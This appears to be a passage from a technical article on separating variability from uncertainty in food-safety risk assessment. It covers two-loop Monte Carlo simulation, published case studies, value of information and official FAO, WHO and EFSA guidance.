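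At an average dose of 100 organisms, the approximate beta-Poisson model gives a 19% risk of infection. Multiplying this by the 95% interval for the chance of illness after infection, about 24% to 43% under Beta(30, 61), gives a risk of illness between 4.4% and 8%. This range is too narrow because the calculation treats a and b as known. The calculation also assumes that the chance of illness after infection does not depend on the dose, a common default with little evidence behind it.

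Vicari, Mokhtari and colleagues (2007), in *Second-order modeling of variability and uncertainty in microbial hazard characterization*, compared the effect of uncertainty about the dose-response curve with the effect of age differences. They fitted a curve to human feeding trials with *Campylobacter jejuni* and used the bootstrap to represent sampling error. They took information on how susceptibility varies with age from FoodNet, a US surveillance system for foodborne illness. They combined the curve and the age data in a two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation, with the population divided into more uniform groups.

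Uncertainty about the dose-response curve dominated the results, and including age made little difference. Vicari and colleagues concluded that identifying the main uncertainties and carrying them through the whole assessment appears more important than modelling variability in greater detail.

The result supports giving a and b a joint distribution, although the study used a log-logistic curve, an S-shaped formula that does not come from the single-hit assumptions and contains no Beta. The result is weaker evidence that variability between hosts is unimportant, because age is only one source of that variability and people of the same age can differ greatly in immunity. The bootstrap captures sampling error within one chosen formula but not doubt about the formula, so the uncertainty could be even larger.

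## Keeping the two apart in a food-safety simulation

A model that follows a microbe from farm to fork can have dozens of inputs, some uncertain and some variable. No formula as simple as N/(N + a + b) separates the spread in its results due to uncertainty from the spread due to variability, but assessors can separate them with a two-dimensional (or second-order) Monte Carlo simulation. An outer loop draws random values for the uncertain inputs, and for each of those draws, an inner loop draws random values for the variable ones.

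### The two loops

1. Label each input as uncertain, variable or both. The plant's one contamination rate is uncertain, and the size of a serving is variable. Refrigerator temperature is both, because it differs between homes and nobody knows exactly how.
2. Draw one value for each uncertain quantity and hold it fixed. For an input that is both uncertain and variable, draw the parameters of its distribution at this step.
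3. Simulate many servings, people or consignments with those values, drawing the variable quantities afresh for each one.
4. Store a summary of the simulated results, such as their mean, their 95th percentile or the share above a legal limit.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat, usually hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the stored summaries is the uncertainty to report.

Suppose a retailer buys the chicken plant's packs in consignments of 1,000 and wants to know how often a consignment will contain more than 100 contaminated packs. The plant's rate has the posterior Beta(3, 49) from the 2 positives in 50 packs. In pseudocode:

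```
repeat 1,000 times                          (outer loop: uncertainty)
    p = one draw from Beta(3, 49)
    repeat 5,000 times                      (inner loop: variability)
        count = one draw from Binomial(1000, p)
    store the mean of the 5,000 counts
    store the share of the 5,000 counts above 100
report the median and 95% interval of each stored summary
```

Moving the second line into the inner loop would give every consignment its own rate, which is the redrawing error again.

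The assessor should write the inner loop first, even though the program starts with the outer one. The European Commission's *Risk assessment of food borne bacterial pathogens* (2002) treats the model of variability as the core, to which the assessor adds uncertainty about the parameters afterwards.

Each pass through the inner loop here represents one consignment. In *A modular process risk model structure for quantitative microbiological risk assessment*, a report for the Dutch public health institute RIVM, Nauta (2001) asks assessors to decide what one iteration represents before choosing distributions, because all the distributions must describe the same kind of event. If one input describes differences between days and another differences between years, a simulation that simply combines them has no clear meaning.

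Some Betas belong in the inner loop. When a factory divides a large batch containing N bacteria into x equal portions, the number in each portion is Binomial with rate 1/x if the bacteria are spread at random. If they clump, the European Commission report replaces the Binomial with a beta-binomial. Draws from that Beta go in the inner loop because it describes how unevenly the bacteria fall among the portions.

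### Reading the band of curves

Each outer draw produces a distribution of results, which can be plotted as a cumulative curve showing the percentage of consignments with at most a given number of contaminated packs. A thousand outer draws give a thousand curves, which together form a band.

| Position in the outer loop | Plant's rate | Mean count per consignment | Middle 95% of consignments |
|---|---|---|---|
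| 2.5th percentile | 1.2% | 12 | About 6 to 19 |
| Median | 5.2% | 52 | About 39 to 66 |
| 97.5th percentile | 13.5% | 135 | About 114 to 156 |

The last column shows variability, and a steeper curve means consignments are more alike. The differences between rows show uncertainty, which appears on the chart as the width of the band. A larger laboratory sample would narrow the band without making the curves steeper.

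A horizontal slice through the band describes a particular kind of consignment. At the height of 97.5%, for example, the curves run from 19 to 156 contaminated packs, so the assessor can report that a bad consignment probably contains between 19 and 156. To answer the retailer's question, the assessor takes a vertical slice at 100 packs. In about 83% of the outer draws, fewer than 1 consignment in 20 exceeds 100 contaminated packs, but in about 5% of them, more than 19 in 20 do.

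A single-loop simulation with one rate per run would give only the overall chance of exceeding 100, which is about 1 in 10. This figure mostly reflects a one-in-ten chance of having chosen a plant whose deliveries are routinely bad, but a retailer could easily take it to mean that one delivery in ten will be bad. Averaging all the curves in the band gives the same figure, so an assessor who publishes only the average no longer shows variability and uncertainty separately.

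The inner loop also needs enough draws to estimate the summary accurately. If an event affects 1 serving in 10,000, then 5,000 inner draws will contain no such event about 61% of the time, and the stored share will be zero. Simulation noise of this kind makes the band wider than the real uncertainty. Where a formula exists, it can replace the inner loop. For the chicken plant, the Binomial formula gives the exact share of consignments above 100 for each draw of the rate.

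### Software

*Evaluating variability and uncertainty separately in microbial quantitative risk assessment* (Pouillot and Delignette-Muller, 2010) introduced two free packages for the statistical language R. The first, fitdistrplus, helps the assessor choose a distribution and fit it to data, including censored measurements such as "below the detection limit". It then uses the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. The second, mc2d, uses those parameters in a two-dimensional simulation that keeps variability and uncertainty separate through the whole chain of calculations. The paper's worked example estimates children's risk of haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a dangerous kidney complication, from *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef.

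In mc2d the user marks each quantity "V" for variability, "U" for uncertainty or "VU" for both. The chicken plant's rate would be "U", and the count per consignment would be "VU" because it varies between consignments and depends on the uncertain rate. The package handles the loops, so the user can't easily redraw the rate by accident, but it can't detect a wrong label.

### How mixing can hide a large outbreak

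Nauta (2000), in *Separation of uncertainty and variability in quantitative microbial risk assessment models*, argued for separating variability from uncertainty, using a simple model of *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, growing in pasteurised milk. The predicted size of an outbreak depended on how the model separated the two, and an assessor who ignored the distinction could overlook a major outbreak.

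Growth is a good test case because bacteria multiply, so a modest error in the growth rate greatly changes the final number. An example with invented figures shows how the outbreak disappears. Suppose that when people drink the milk, the concentration of *B. cereus* averages 3.4 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2,500 per gram, and that a carton counts as hazardous above 5, or 100,000 per gram. Because of storage, the concentration varies between cartons with a standard deviation of 0.7. The assessor is also unsure how fast this strain grows, and this uncertainty shifts the estimates for all cartons up or down together, also with a standard deviation of 0.7.

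| Simulation | Hazardous cartons among 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both quantities drawn afresh for each carton | 5,300 | About 5,160 to 5,440 |
| Strain's growth drawn once per outer loop | 1,100 (median) | About 1 to 37,000 |

Both rows have a mean of 5,300 hazardous cartons. In the first, fast and slow growth cancel out across the cartons, so a total of 37,000 can't occur. In the second, the most likely total is much lower than the mean, but there is a 2.5% chance of 37,000 or more. A health authority deciding how much hospital capacity to keep in reserve would want to know about the second row. The first row would be right, however, if the growth rate differed independently from carton to carton.

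In the RIVM report of the following year, Nauta applies the approach to a larger case, *B. cereus* in packs of chilled broccoli purée, and breaks the route from factory to refrigerator into modules. Each module represents one of six processes: growth, inactivation, mixing, partitioning, removal and cross-contamination. Nauta estimates that, if the contaminating strain can grow in the cold, up to 6.5% of packs exceed 100,000 bacteria per gram when the consumer takes them out of the refrigerator. The assessment stops there because no dose-response model for *B. cereus* existed.

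The 6.5% is a share of packs, so it describes variability. Nauta calls it uncertain, but the report's summary gives no interval for it. This may be because, as Nauta argues elsewhere in the report, including uncertainty about some parameters while neglecting it for others is not a meaningful way to assess uncertainty in the risk. Nauta suggests instead assessing uncertainty for every uncertain parameter, by expert judgment if necessary, or describing it in words. Several of the assessments below do not meet this demanding standard.

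### The FDA assessment: uncertainty without variability

By contrast, FDA's assessment of drug-resistant *Campylobacter* in chicken, whose appendix supplied the earlier flat-prior formula, simulated only the uncertainty about average values. FDA distinguishes differences between individuals, randomness and uncertainty, but chose this approach because it argues that including all three correctly would take a three-dimensional model, too complex to write or run. The outputs are "nominal means", the average numbers of cases if the same year could be repeated many times.

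The assessment also avoids modelling the farm, the slaughterhouse and the kitchen. It starts from people who are known to have been ill and works backwards, then forwards:

- In 1999 a surveillance network covering about 9.5% of the US population recorded 3,851 laboratory-confirmed *Campylobacter* infections, equivalent to about 50,700 nationally.
- Most infected people never reach a laboratory. FDA divided by the probabilities that a sick person seeks care, that the doctor obtains a stool sample, that the laboratory tests it for *Campylobacter* and that the test finds it. This gave a mean of 1.70 million infections, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 2.68 million.
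- FDA then multiplied by the probabilities that an infection comes from chicken, that it resists fluoroquinolones (a class of antibiotics), that the patient seeks care and that the doctor prescribes a fluoroquinolone. The result was 11,477 people given a drug that was unlikely to work well, with a 90% interval from 6,412 to 18,978.

Most of the proportions have Beta distributions based on survey or laboratory data. For the numbers of reported cases, FDA used the Gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about the mean of a Poisson count, as the Beta does for the rate of a Binomial. If surveillance records X cases, FDA gives the mean a Gamma(X, 1) distribution. Like Haldane's Beta(0, 0), this fails when X is zero, as it was for invasive infections at New York's surveillance site in 1998. The failure has little effect here because only about 1% of confirmed cases are invasive.

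The probability of seeking care appears twice in the calculation, once as a divisor and once as a multiplier. Because both steps use the same draw, the uncertainty about it cancels out of the final number. If the model had drawn it separately for each step, it would have added uncertainty that doesn't exist. FDA likewise put each input common to 1998 and 1999 in a single spreadsheet cell that both years' calculations used.

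Uncertainty can also change the average. With every input set to its expected value, FDA's spreadsheet gives 1.49 million infections and 10,338 affected patients for 1999, about 10% to 12% below the simulated means. The gap arises mainly because the model divides by uncertain inputs. If the share of cases detected is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, 100 detected cases imply either 2,000 or 667 infections, an average of 1,333, while dividing by the mean share of 10% gives 1,000. Washburn's advice to replace every Beta with its mean was sound for the bioterrorism event tree but would have biased this assessment.

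Leaving out chance makes little difference here, because it contributes only about a thousandth of the variance in the number of people affected in a year. FDA proposes drawing that number from a Poisson distribution with the nominal mean. At a mean of 11,477, this adds a standard deviation of 107, compared with nearly 4,000 from uncertainty about the mean. Large outbreaks would make cases cluster and increase chance's share of the variance, but about 99% of *Campylobacter* cases are sporadic.

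Leaving out differences between people is a more serious omission. The average risk for a US citizen was about 1 in 24,000 in 1999, but that average is a poor guide to the risk for someone with weak immunity. FDA partly compensates by giving the risk for narrower groups. Among people with a *Campylobacter* infection who sought care and received an antibiotic, the risk was 6.2%, with a 90% interval from 4.2% to 8.3%. The upper end of that interval is twice the lower end, compared with three times for citizens in general, because the estimate for this group depends little on the number of unreported infections.

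The numbers led FDA's veterinary centre to propose withdrawing approval for Bayer's poultry fluoroquinolone in 2000, and in January 2003 the Animal Health Institute, an industry group, filed a formal petition challenging the assessment's data quality, as the Center for Effective Government's *Organization Submits Second Data Quality Challenge on Antibiotics for Poultry* reports.

### Does "0 to 11.5" concern expected or actual illnesses?

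FDA stated which number its interval concerned. This is harder to work out in *Case studies in Bayesian microbial risk assessments* (Kennedy, Clough and Turner, 2009), which estimates how many British children aged 1½ to 4½ become ill each year from toxin-producing *E. coli* O157 in pasteurised milk. The milk can still carry the bacterium when pasteurisation fails.

The simulation effectively had two loops, although the researchers did not call them that. The program began each of 1,000 repeats by drawing the uncertain inputs. Many of these were rates and proportions with Beta(1, 1) priors that the researchers had updated with data. The dose-response parameters were drawn in pairs from a joint posterior. The program next simulated contamination in the milk that 1,858 children in a national diet survey had drunk, calculated each child's probability of illness from the dose, and drew at random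 whether the child fell ill. The researchers then scaled the number of illnesses up to the national population.

The published estimate is 8.6 illnesses a year, with a 95% interval from 0 to 11.5. Kennedy and colleagues describe the interval as one for the expected number, which can't be zero if milk is ever contaminated. They acknowledge this and attribute the zeros to rounding and the limited number of iterations.

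The interval also does not fit the actual number of illnesses in a year. If the expected number were known to be exactly 8.6 and cases were independent, the actual number would still vary by chance from about 3 to 15. Uncertainty about the expected number should normally widen that range, yet the published upper limit is 11.5. A few repeats with very large outbreaks could explain the mismatch by raising the mean, but then 8.6 would not represent a typical year.

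The interval is most likely for the expected number plus simulation noise, because each repeat estimates a rare event from a small sample. Adding up the children's probabilities of illness, instead of drawing who falls ill, would improve the simulation. For three children with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, the program would store 0.006 expected illnesses, whereas random draws would nearly always give zero. Some repeats might still give zero because none of the simulated milk is contaminated, so the inner loop would also need more milk. To get the actual number of illnesses, an assessor could then draw from a Poisson distribution for each stored expected number, and report separate intervals for the expected and actual numbers.

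The study also estimates that banning pasteurisation on farms would lower the figure from 8.6 to 6.4, with an interval from 0 to 11. The intervals with and without the ban overlap almost completely, but this doesn't show that the ban might be useless, because the same unknown dose-response curve and contamination rates apply in both cases. The assessor should run both policies on each outer draw, store the difference and report an interval for the differences.

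### Point estimates in place of variability

Makita, Fèvre and colleagues (2010), in *How Human Brucellosis Incidence in Urban Kampala Can Be Reduced Most Efficiently*, applied FDA's simplification to another disease, brucellosis, which causes recurrent fever and which people can catch from raw milk. They had no dose-response model, so they assumed, as FDA had, that the number of human cases is proportional to the quantity of contaminated food.

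The model traces milk from four producing areas through several kinds of seller to consumers in Kampala, Uganda. Of 57 samples of milk from Mbarara, the largest source, 8 tested positive. With a flat prior and a correction for the test's errors, the estimated contamination rate for Mbarara milk was 11.5%, with a 90% interval from 3.9% to 20.6%. An estimated 12.6% of informally sold milk across the city was contaminated, with an interval from 6.8% to 18.9%.

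Makita and colleagues labelled the main inputs as uncertainty or variability but judged the model too complex for two loops, so they replaced the variable inputs with point estimates and ran the simulation again. The interval became 7.0% to 18.9%, almost the same as before.

Fixing the variable inputs is a quick and useful check. If the interval hardly changes, nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty, and a second loop would add little to this estimate. The check works here because the output is an average over the whole city, so differences between sellers and days largely cancel out. The variable inputs would matter far more for the chance that one shop's milk is contaminated on a given day, and fixing them would remove the differences that estimate is meant to describe.

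The check also depends on the labels being correct. The study counts a rainfall adjustment as variability, but the adjustment comes from bootstrapped averages of seven years of records, and more years would make those averages more precise. By the definitions used here, it is therefore uncertainty, although fixing it happened to do no harm.

An interval can be narrow even when much is unknown. The study estimates 1,009 human cases a year, with a 90% interval from 929 to 1,082. But it counts only diagnoses in large hospitals, and the researchers warn that the true figure may be far higher because many patients go to small clinics or to none. For policies, Makita and colleagues report the uncertainty in the reduction, which the comparison of milk bans above needed. They estimate that centres for boiling milk on the edge of Kampala, with 90% compliance, would cut contaminated milk by 82%, with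 an interval from 71% to 89%.

### Finding the inputs that matter

After a simulation, assessors usually run a sensitivity analysis to find which inputs most influence the result. An ordinary analysis gives each input one score. If refrigerator temperature scores highly, this could be because temperatures differ greatly between homes or because nobody has measured enough refrigerators. Better refrigerators or advice to consumers would help with the first problem, and a survey would help with the second.

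*Sensitivity Analysis of a Two-Dimensional Quantitative Microbiological Risk Assessment* (2011) proposes a way to score each input separately for variability and uncertainty. Every simulated value has a position in the variability distribution, such as an unusually warm refrigerator among those in the population, and a position in the uncertainty distribution, such as a population of refrigerators warmer than the assessor's best estimate. The procedure relates the estimated risk to both positions. It can also score uncertainty about the choice of model or scenario. The case study is listeriosis from deli meats.

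The paper compares two ways of calculating the scores, one resembling analysis of variance and the other using Sobol indices. The basic Sobol index of an input is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the assessor learned that input's value:

Sobol index = variance of the expected output given the input / total variance of the output

In the earlier forecast for the chicken plant's next 1,000 packs, the unknown rate's 95% share of the variance is its Sobol index.

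Kennedy and colleagues' second case study shows what is lost by mixing variability and uncertainty. They analysed a model of how *E. coli* O157 spreads in a dairy herd, using a statistical approximation that needed only 500 runs. Two inputs explained 82.8% of the variance in prevalence among weaned animals. The animals' recovery rate contributed 54%, the concentration of bacteria in faeces 22.6%, and the interaction between them the rest. They concluded that control efforts should aim to change these two inputs, for instance by vaccination or diet.

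However, the input ranges mixed uncertainty with differences between farms. If recovery rates differ greatly between farms, something about the farms with faster recovery might be worth copying. If the rate is similar everywhere but poorly known, the 54% mostly reflects uncertainty about it, and the first step would be to study infected cattle. Changing the recovery rate might reduce prevalence in either case, but the score doesn't show how far any real farm could change it.

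### Practice in 2025 and 2026

According to the European Commission's 2002 report, microbial risk assessors rarely separated variability from uncertainty. Free software has since made separating them much easier, but some assessors still use single-loop simulations. For example, *Risk Assessment of Foodborne Pathogens in Ready-to-Eat Poached Chicken in Shanghai, China* (2026) simulates variability and uncertainty together in 100,000 iterations.

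Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) loaded both fitdistrplus and mc2d for *Quantitative Risk Assessment of Hepatitis E Virus from Shellfish Consumption*, but the procedure they describe has only one loop. Each of 100,000 iterations draws a new prevalence from its Beta posterior, along with a new viral load, portion size and effect of cooking. For city dwellers who eat shellfish raw, the median risk of infection is about 4.6 in a million per year, and the 97.5th percentile is about 65 in a million.

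Most of the range in the paper's results is variability, although the paper calls it a confidence or credible interval, which suggests uncertainty. The posterior for prevalence is fairly narrow, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 4.0%, and on a logarithmic scale it accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the risk from raw shellfish. Nearly all the rest comes from differences between shellfish and between meals. Testing thousands more shellfish for the virus would therefore barely narrow the published range.

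The largest uncertainties are missing from it. Laboratories count copies of the virus's genetic material, and the model assumes that 1 copy in 1,000 represents an infectious virus. Xie and colleagues note that the true ratio might be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, which would raise or lower the risk about tenfold, but they keep the ratio fixed for lack of data. Nauta warned against this selective treatment. A two-dimensional simulation could draw the ratio once per outer loop from a wide distribution based on expert judgment, and the width of the resulting band would show how uncertain the absolute risk is. The comparison between raw and cooked shellfish would still hold, because the same ratio applies to both.

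Three further details should make a reader cautious about the figures:

- The prevalence pools 39 positives in 1,657 samples from the literature with 14 in 60 from the researchers' own tests, or 2.4% with 23%. The narrow Beta treats these as estimates of one rate, although they are nearly tenfold apart.
- The formula for annual risk applies one simulated meal to every meal in the year, about 104 for city dwellers. Someone who draws a heavily contaminated portion therefore eats it 104 times, which exaggerates the differences between people.
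- The abstract gives an annual risk of 38 in a million for raw shellfish in cities, about eight times the median in the results.

*Health and environmental impacts of shifting to plant-based analogues*, a 2025 assessment of replacing animal foods with plant-based substitutes, uses the full two-dimensional method. Its structure would suit a microbial model equally well. Exposure varies because people eat differently, and the assessment models it with Gamma distributions. The effect of a food on disease risk and the healthy years of life lost to each disease are unknown averages, so they go in the uncertainty dimension. The simulation ran 1,000 iterations for variability and 5,000 for uncertainty. Outside food, *A Quantitative Environmental Risk Assessment for Microplastics in Sewage Sludge* (2025) applies the method to plastic particles in farmland and presents it as new to that field.

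Running a simulation in two loops doesn't guarantee that it separates variability from uncertainty. *Priority Control of Agricultural and Traffic Sources of Soil Heavy Metals* (2025) used 200 outer and 10,000 inner iterations, but it treated whichever input contributed most to the variance as uncertain and put it in the outer loop, whether that input was a poorly known constant or a real difference between people. It then used the mean of all 2 million results, which a single loop would have given.

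*Concentrations and Probabilistic Health Risks of Seven Metals*, a 2026 study of face and eye cosmetics, used mc2d with 5,000 iterations for variability and 200 for uncertainty. The only input in the uncertainty dimension is body weight, although differences in weight between people are variability. The resulting band of curves therefore shows how exposure differs between lighter and heavier users. It doesn't include uncertainty about how much metal the skin absorbs, because the study fixes absorption at a single value.

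## Deciding whether the separation matters

A two-loop simulation takes longer to build, check and explain than a single-loop one, so an assessor needs to know whether the extra work could change a decision. Sometimes it can't, because the decision depends only on the average rate.

Suppose a retailer holds a lot of 1,000 packs from the chicken plant. Discarding the lot costs $5,000. Each contaminated pack that reaches a customer costs $100 on average in refunds and claims. The retailer wants the lowest expected cost and has no time for more tests. With a cost of c per contaminated pack, N packs and a rate with mean m, the expected cost of releasing the lot is

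at a known rate p: c · N · p

at an unknown rate: the average of c · N · p, which is c · N · m

As with a single trial, the width of the distribution doesn't affect the expected cost. Beta(3, 49), Beta(30, 490) and complete certainty that the rate is 5.8% all give an expected cost of about $5,770, so the retailer should discard the lot in each case. Which packs share a rate doesn't matter either. But the proof requires that the cost be proportional to the count and that the retailer can learn nothing more before deciding.

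### When more testing is possible

New results change the estimate of a poorly known rate much more than the estimate of a well-known one. One positive test raises the mean of Beta(1, 1) from 0.50 to 0.67, but it raises the mean of Beta(50, 50) only to 0.505. In general, one positive raises the mean m of Beta(a, b) by (1 − m)/(a + b + 1).

Suppose the retailer can now test 30 more packs from the same production before deciding. Releasing the lot is cheaper than discarding it if the mean rate is below 5%. If the retailer starts from Beta(3, 49), the tests could turn out as follows.

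| Positives in 30 packs | Probability | New mean rate | Better choice | Saving compared with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 3.7% | Release | $1,341 |
| 1 | 28% | 4.9% | Release | $122 |
| 2 or more | 47% | 6.1% or more | Discard | $0 |

Weighting each saving by its probability gives $362, the expected value of the sample information. The National Research Council advises paying for a study only if its results could change the decision and the expected gain exceeds the cost. At $10 a pack, the 30 tests cost $300, which is less than the expected gain, so they are worth buying.

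With Beta(30, 490), the same tests have no value, because even 30 clean packs would lower the mean only to 5.5% and the retailer would still discard the lot. Changing the decision would take more than 80 clean packs in a row. The tests would still narrow the distribution slightly, which is why the Council treats a reduction in variance as only the first step in valuing information.

Small samples can be worthless even when the rate is poorly known. With a Beta(3, 49) prior, eight clean packs bring the mean down to exactly 5%, so testing eight packs or fewer can't save the retailer anything. Testing ten packs is worth $93 but costs $100.

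The Council also describes the value of perfect information about a single input, which is the most that any study of that input could be worth. For the plant's rate, this value is about $850 per lot under Beta(3, 49) and $120 per lot under Beta(30, 490). If the retailer faces the same choice for 100 lots with the same unknown rate, perfect information is worth 100 times as much.

All of this assumes that the tested packs share their rate with the rest of the lot. If each pack had its own independent rate from a known Beta distribution, testing some packs would provide no information about the others and so would have no value. A model that redraws the rate for each pack therefore misses the value of testing and understates the spread of the count.

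### Equal probabilities, unequal firmness

Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both give the next trial a 50% chance of success, although Beta(50, 50) rests on far more evidence. *Ralph's Random Probability Assignment* (2017) describes a similar contrast. Ralph assigns a 50% probability both to a coin landing heads and to life ever having existed on Mars. He expects new evidence to change his view of the coin very little, but evidence of life on Mars could change his view of Mars drastically.

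The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that such cases create a paradox for anyone who treats probability as a measure of knowledge. Suppose a person who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of one half. The person then reads a report that about half of a very large number of tosses came up heads. The person now knows a great deal about the penny but still gives heads on the next toss a probability of one half. If evidence is relevant only when it changes a probability, this "ideal evidence" seems irrelevant.

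Popper was criticising the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the argument for it, roughly the amount of relevant evidence. O'Donnell (1992), in *Keynes's Weight of Argument and Popper's Paradox of Ideal Evidence*, defends Keynes by adding to his definitions of irrelevance. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, measures weight by how imprecise a probability is. On that approach, accumulating tosses do change the penny's probability of heads, which might start as a wide range and shrink towards one half.

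The Beta distribution offers another answer. Suppose the report covers a million tosses, exactly half of them heads. Someone who started from Beta(1, 1) now has Beta(500,001, 500,001). The chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, but the chance of heads on both of the next two tosses has fallen from one third to one quarter. One more head would now raise the probability of heads by less than a millionth. The report is therefore irrelevant to a bet on one toss but highly relevant to a bet on two and to deciding whether to watch more tosses before betting.

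The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls the stability of a probability as further evidence comes in its "resilience". The physicist E. T. Jaynes represented the same idea with a distribution, which *Ap distribution* (2024) explains as a person's present expectations about the probability they would assign after infinite evidence. The mean of the distribution is their current probability, and its width shows how far they expect that probability to move. A comment under the online post *the ap distribution* points out that standard statistics books already contain this idea, as the unknown parameter of a Binomial model.

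A probability can be resilient to one kind of evidence and fragile to another. After a million tosses, further tosses would barely change the penny's 50%, but a slow-motion film of the next toss could move it close to 0% or 100%. For life on Mars, there is no series of trials whose rate anyone could learn. A single fossil could almost settle the question, and adding one "success" to a Beta distribution would badly understate its effect. So before using a + b to measure resilience, an assessor should check that the expected evidence will consist of more trials of the same kind.

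### When outcomes share an unknown rate

Uncertainty about a rate can affect a decision even when nobody can learn more. Suppose two cattle farmers are considering sharing a pasture. Each herd has a 50% chance of carrying an infectious disease, and the herds' infections are independent once the regional infection rate is known. Sharing saves the farmers $1,000 in total. If exactly one herd is infected, the disease spreads to the other and costs $4,000.

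| Distribution of the regional rate | Both infected | Exactly one infected | Neither infected | Expected gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 46% | 8% | 46% | $667 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 26% | 49% | 26% | −$951 |

The chance that both farms are infected is the rate's variance plus the square of its mean, or 0.21 + 0.25 in the upper row and 0.006 + 0.25 in the lower. Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%, so the farms are probably both infected or both clean, and in either case sharing does no further harm. The two rows lead to opposite decisions, although each farm's own risk is the same in both.

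More often, the shared uncertainty makes things worse because many failures can occur together. Bier and Lin (2013), in *On the Treatment of Uncertainty and Variability in Making Decisions About Risk*, emphasize that epistemic uncertainty can make the risks to different people or at different facilities dependent on each other. They show why this matters for judging whether one technology is acceptable and for comparing the risks of several technologies.

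In an invented example, a country plans 100 plants and can choose between two designs. With the established design, each plant is known to have a 1% chance of a serious accident during its life, independently of the others. The new design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. If it does, each plant has a 10% chance of an accident, and if not, none has any. Both designs give a 1% risk per plant and one expected accident in total, so a rule based only on the risk per plant can't distinguish them. But the chance of ten or more accidents is less than 1 in 10 million with the established design and about 1 in 18 with the new one. The chance of no accidents is 37% with the established design and 90% with the new one.

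Which design is better depends on how much worse ten accidents are than one, and on whether the country must commit to all 100 plants at once. If it can build a few first and look for the flaw, the new design becomes more attractive, because the country can resolve the uncertainty before spending most of the money.

Bier and Lin also warn that the effort of a two-dimensional simulation may be largely wasted if decision-makers don't understand what it implies. For the two designs, a minister would probably learn more from the chance of ten or more accidents than from a band of curves.

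### When costs are not proportional to the count

Suppose that more than 100 contaminated packs among the retailer's 1,000 would trigger a recall costing $20,000. If the packs share one unknown contamination rate, described by Beta(3, 49), the chance of a recall is about 1 in 10, and the expected cost is about $2,000. If the rate were known to be 5.8%, the chance would be negligible. Recall insurance costing $500 would therefore be worth buying only in the first case.

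The same thing happens less abruptly when costs rise with the square of the count. The expected square is the squared mean plus the variance. It is about 4,400 for Beta(3, 49) and 3,380 for a known rate of 5.8%, so uncertainty about the rate raises the expected cost by 30%.

Uncertainty can also lower the expected cost if most of the damage comes from the first bad pack. Suppose the plant loses a contract if any of the next 50 packs is contaminated. The earlier figures for a completely clean run give a 94.9% chance of losing the contract at a known rate of 5.8%, but an 87.5% chance under Beta(3, 49).

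These decisions don't require two loops. If the retailer can't learn more, the expected cost depends only on the overall distribution of the count. A single-loop simulation gives that distribution correctly if it draws one shared rate per run, so the assessor need not report uncertainty and variability separately. Separate results become useful when someone could still reduce the uncertainty, or could treat some people or products differently from others.

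### When some people are at greater risk

FAO points out that understanding variability can help managers direct measures at particular groups, such as children, or reduce extremes, such as unusually long or warm storage. Managers cannot identify these groups or extremes from an average risk alone.

Suppose a million people eat a food that makes 1 in 10,000 of them (100 people) ill each year. Warning someone costs $1 and halves their risk, and each illness costs $5,000. Warning everybody would cost $1 million and prevent $250,000 worth of illness, so it isn't worthwhile. But suppose that 5% of consumers have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have a risk of 1 in 19,000. Warning only the susceptible 5% costs $50,000 and prevents $125,000 worth of illness, a net gain of $75,000.

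Now suppose the same figures describe uncertainty. Everyone has the same risk, with a 5% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 and a 95% chance that it is 1 in 19,000, so there is no group to target. If a study could reveal the true risk, it would have a 5% chance of showing that warning everybody would be worth a net $1.5 million. The study's expected value is again $75,000.

The curve and the possible gain are the same in both situations, but the health authority has to do different things to obtain the gain. With variability, it needs a way to recognize the susceptible people. FAO cautions that they may not fall into an easily identified category such as an age group. With uncertainty, the authority needs research, and there is a 95% chance that the research will show that a warning is not worthwhile.

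### What official guidance asks

FAO's 2009 guidelines favour separating uncertainty from variability and randomness as far as possible, but say that this can be difficult and is "only necessary if the decision is affected". They also warn against leaving uncertainty out unless an analysis shows that the effect is minimal, because the results could otherwise inspire too much confidence. An assessor following this advice can therefore use a simple model, but needs some test before relying on it.

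The 2021 guidance from FAO and WHO suggests several such tests. One is for data whose meaning is unclear. For example, the standard deviation of a published growth rate might describe differences between experiments, imprecise measurement or both. The assessor can assign different shares of the spread to variability and uncertainty and see how the results change. In the earlier milk example, attributing all the spread to variability gives almost exactly 5,300 hazardous cartons among 100,000, while attributing it all to uncertainty gives a 5.3% chance that all 100,000 are hazardous. If the decision is the same at both extremes, the assessor can probably stop there.

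Another test compares a run in which the uncertain inputs are fixed at their expected values with a run in which they vary along with everything else. This works only if the assessor compares the number on which the decision depends. For the chicken plant, both runs give an average of 58 contaminated packs, but the chance of more than 100 rises from almost zero in the first run to 1 in 10 in the second, so comparing only the averages would miss the effect of uncertainty. The test also fails if the second run contains the redrawing error.

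FAO and WHO say that two-dimensional modelling is "not a necessity" and that working through scenarios by hand can be more informative than applying it blindly. They let risk managers decide whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough to make a decision. This is sensible because the answer depends on costs that assessors may not know.

EFSA's 2018 opinion, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, links uncertainty to spending on research, which may reduce it, and variability to spending on management measures, which can change it, for example by reducing the highest exposures. The opinion adds that research can also increase uncertainty by uncovering a problem nobody had considered.

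According to EFSA, whether to separate variability from uncertainty depends on whether the question concerns a population or one member of it. Toxicologists often use a standard factor to convert a safe dose for animals into one for humans, although the true difference varies from chemical to chemical. When assessing one chemical, EFSA treats this variability as part of the uncertainty, because nobody knows where that chemical lies in the range. For the combined risk from many chemicals, EFSA wants the two kept apart, because the variability partly cancels out across chemicals, as it does across batches of chicken, while the uncertainty does not.

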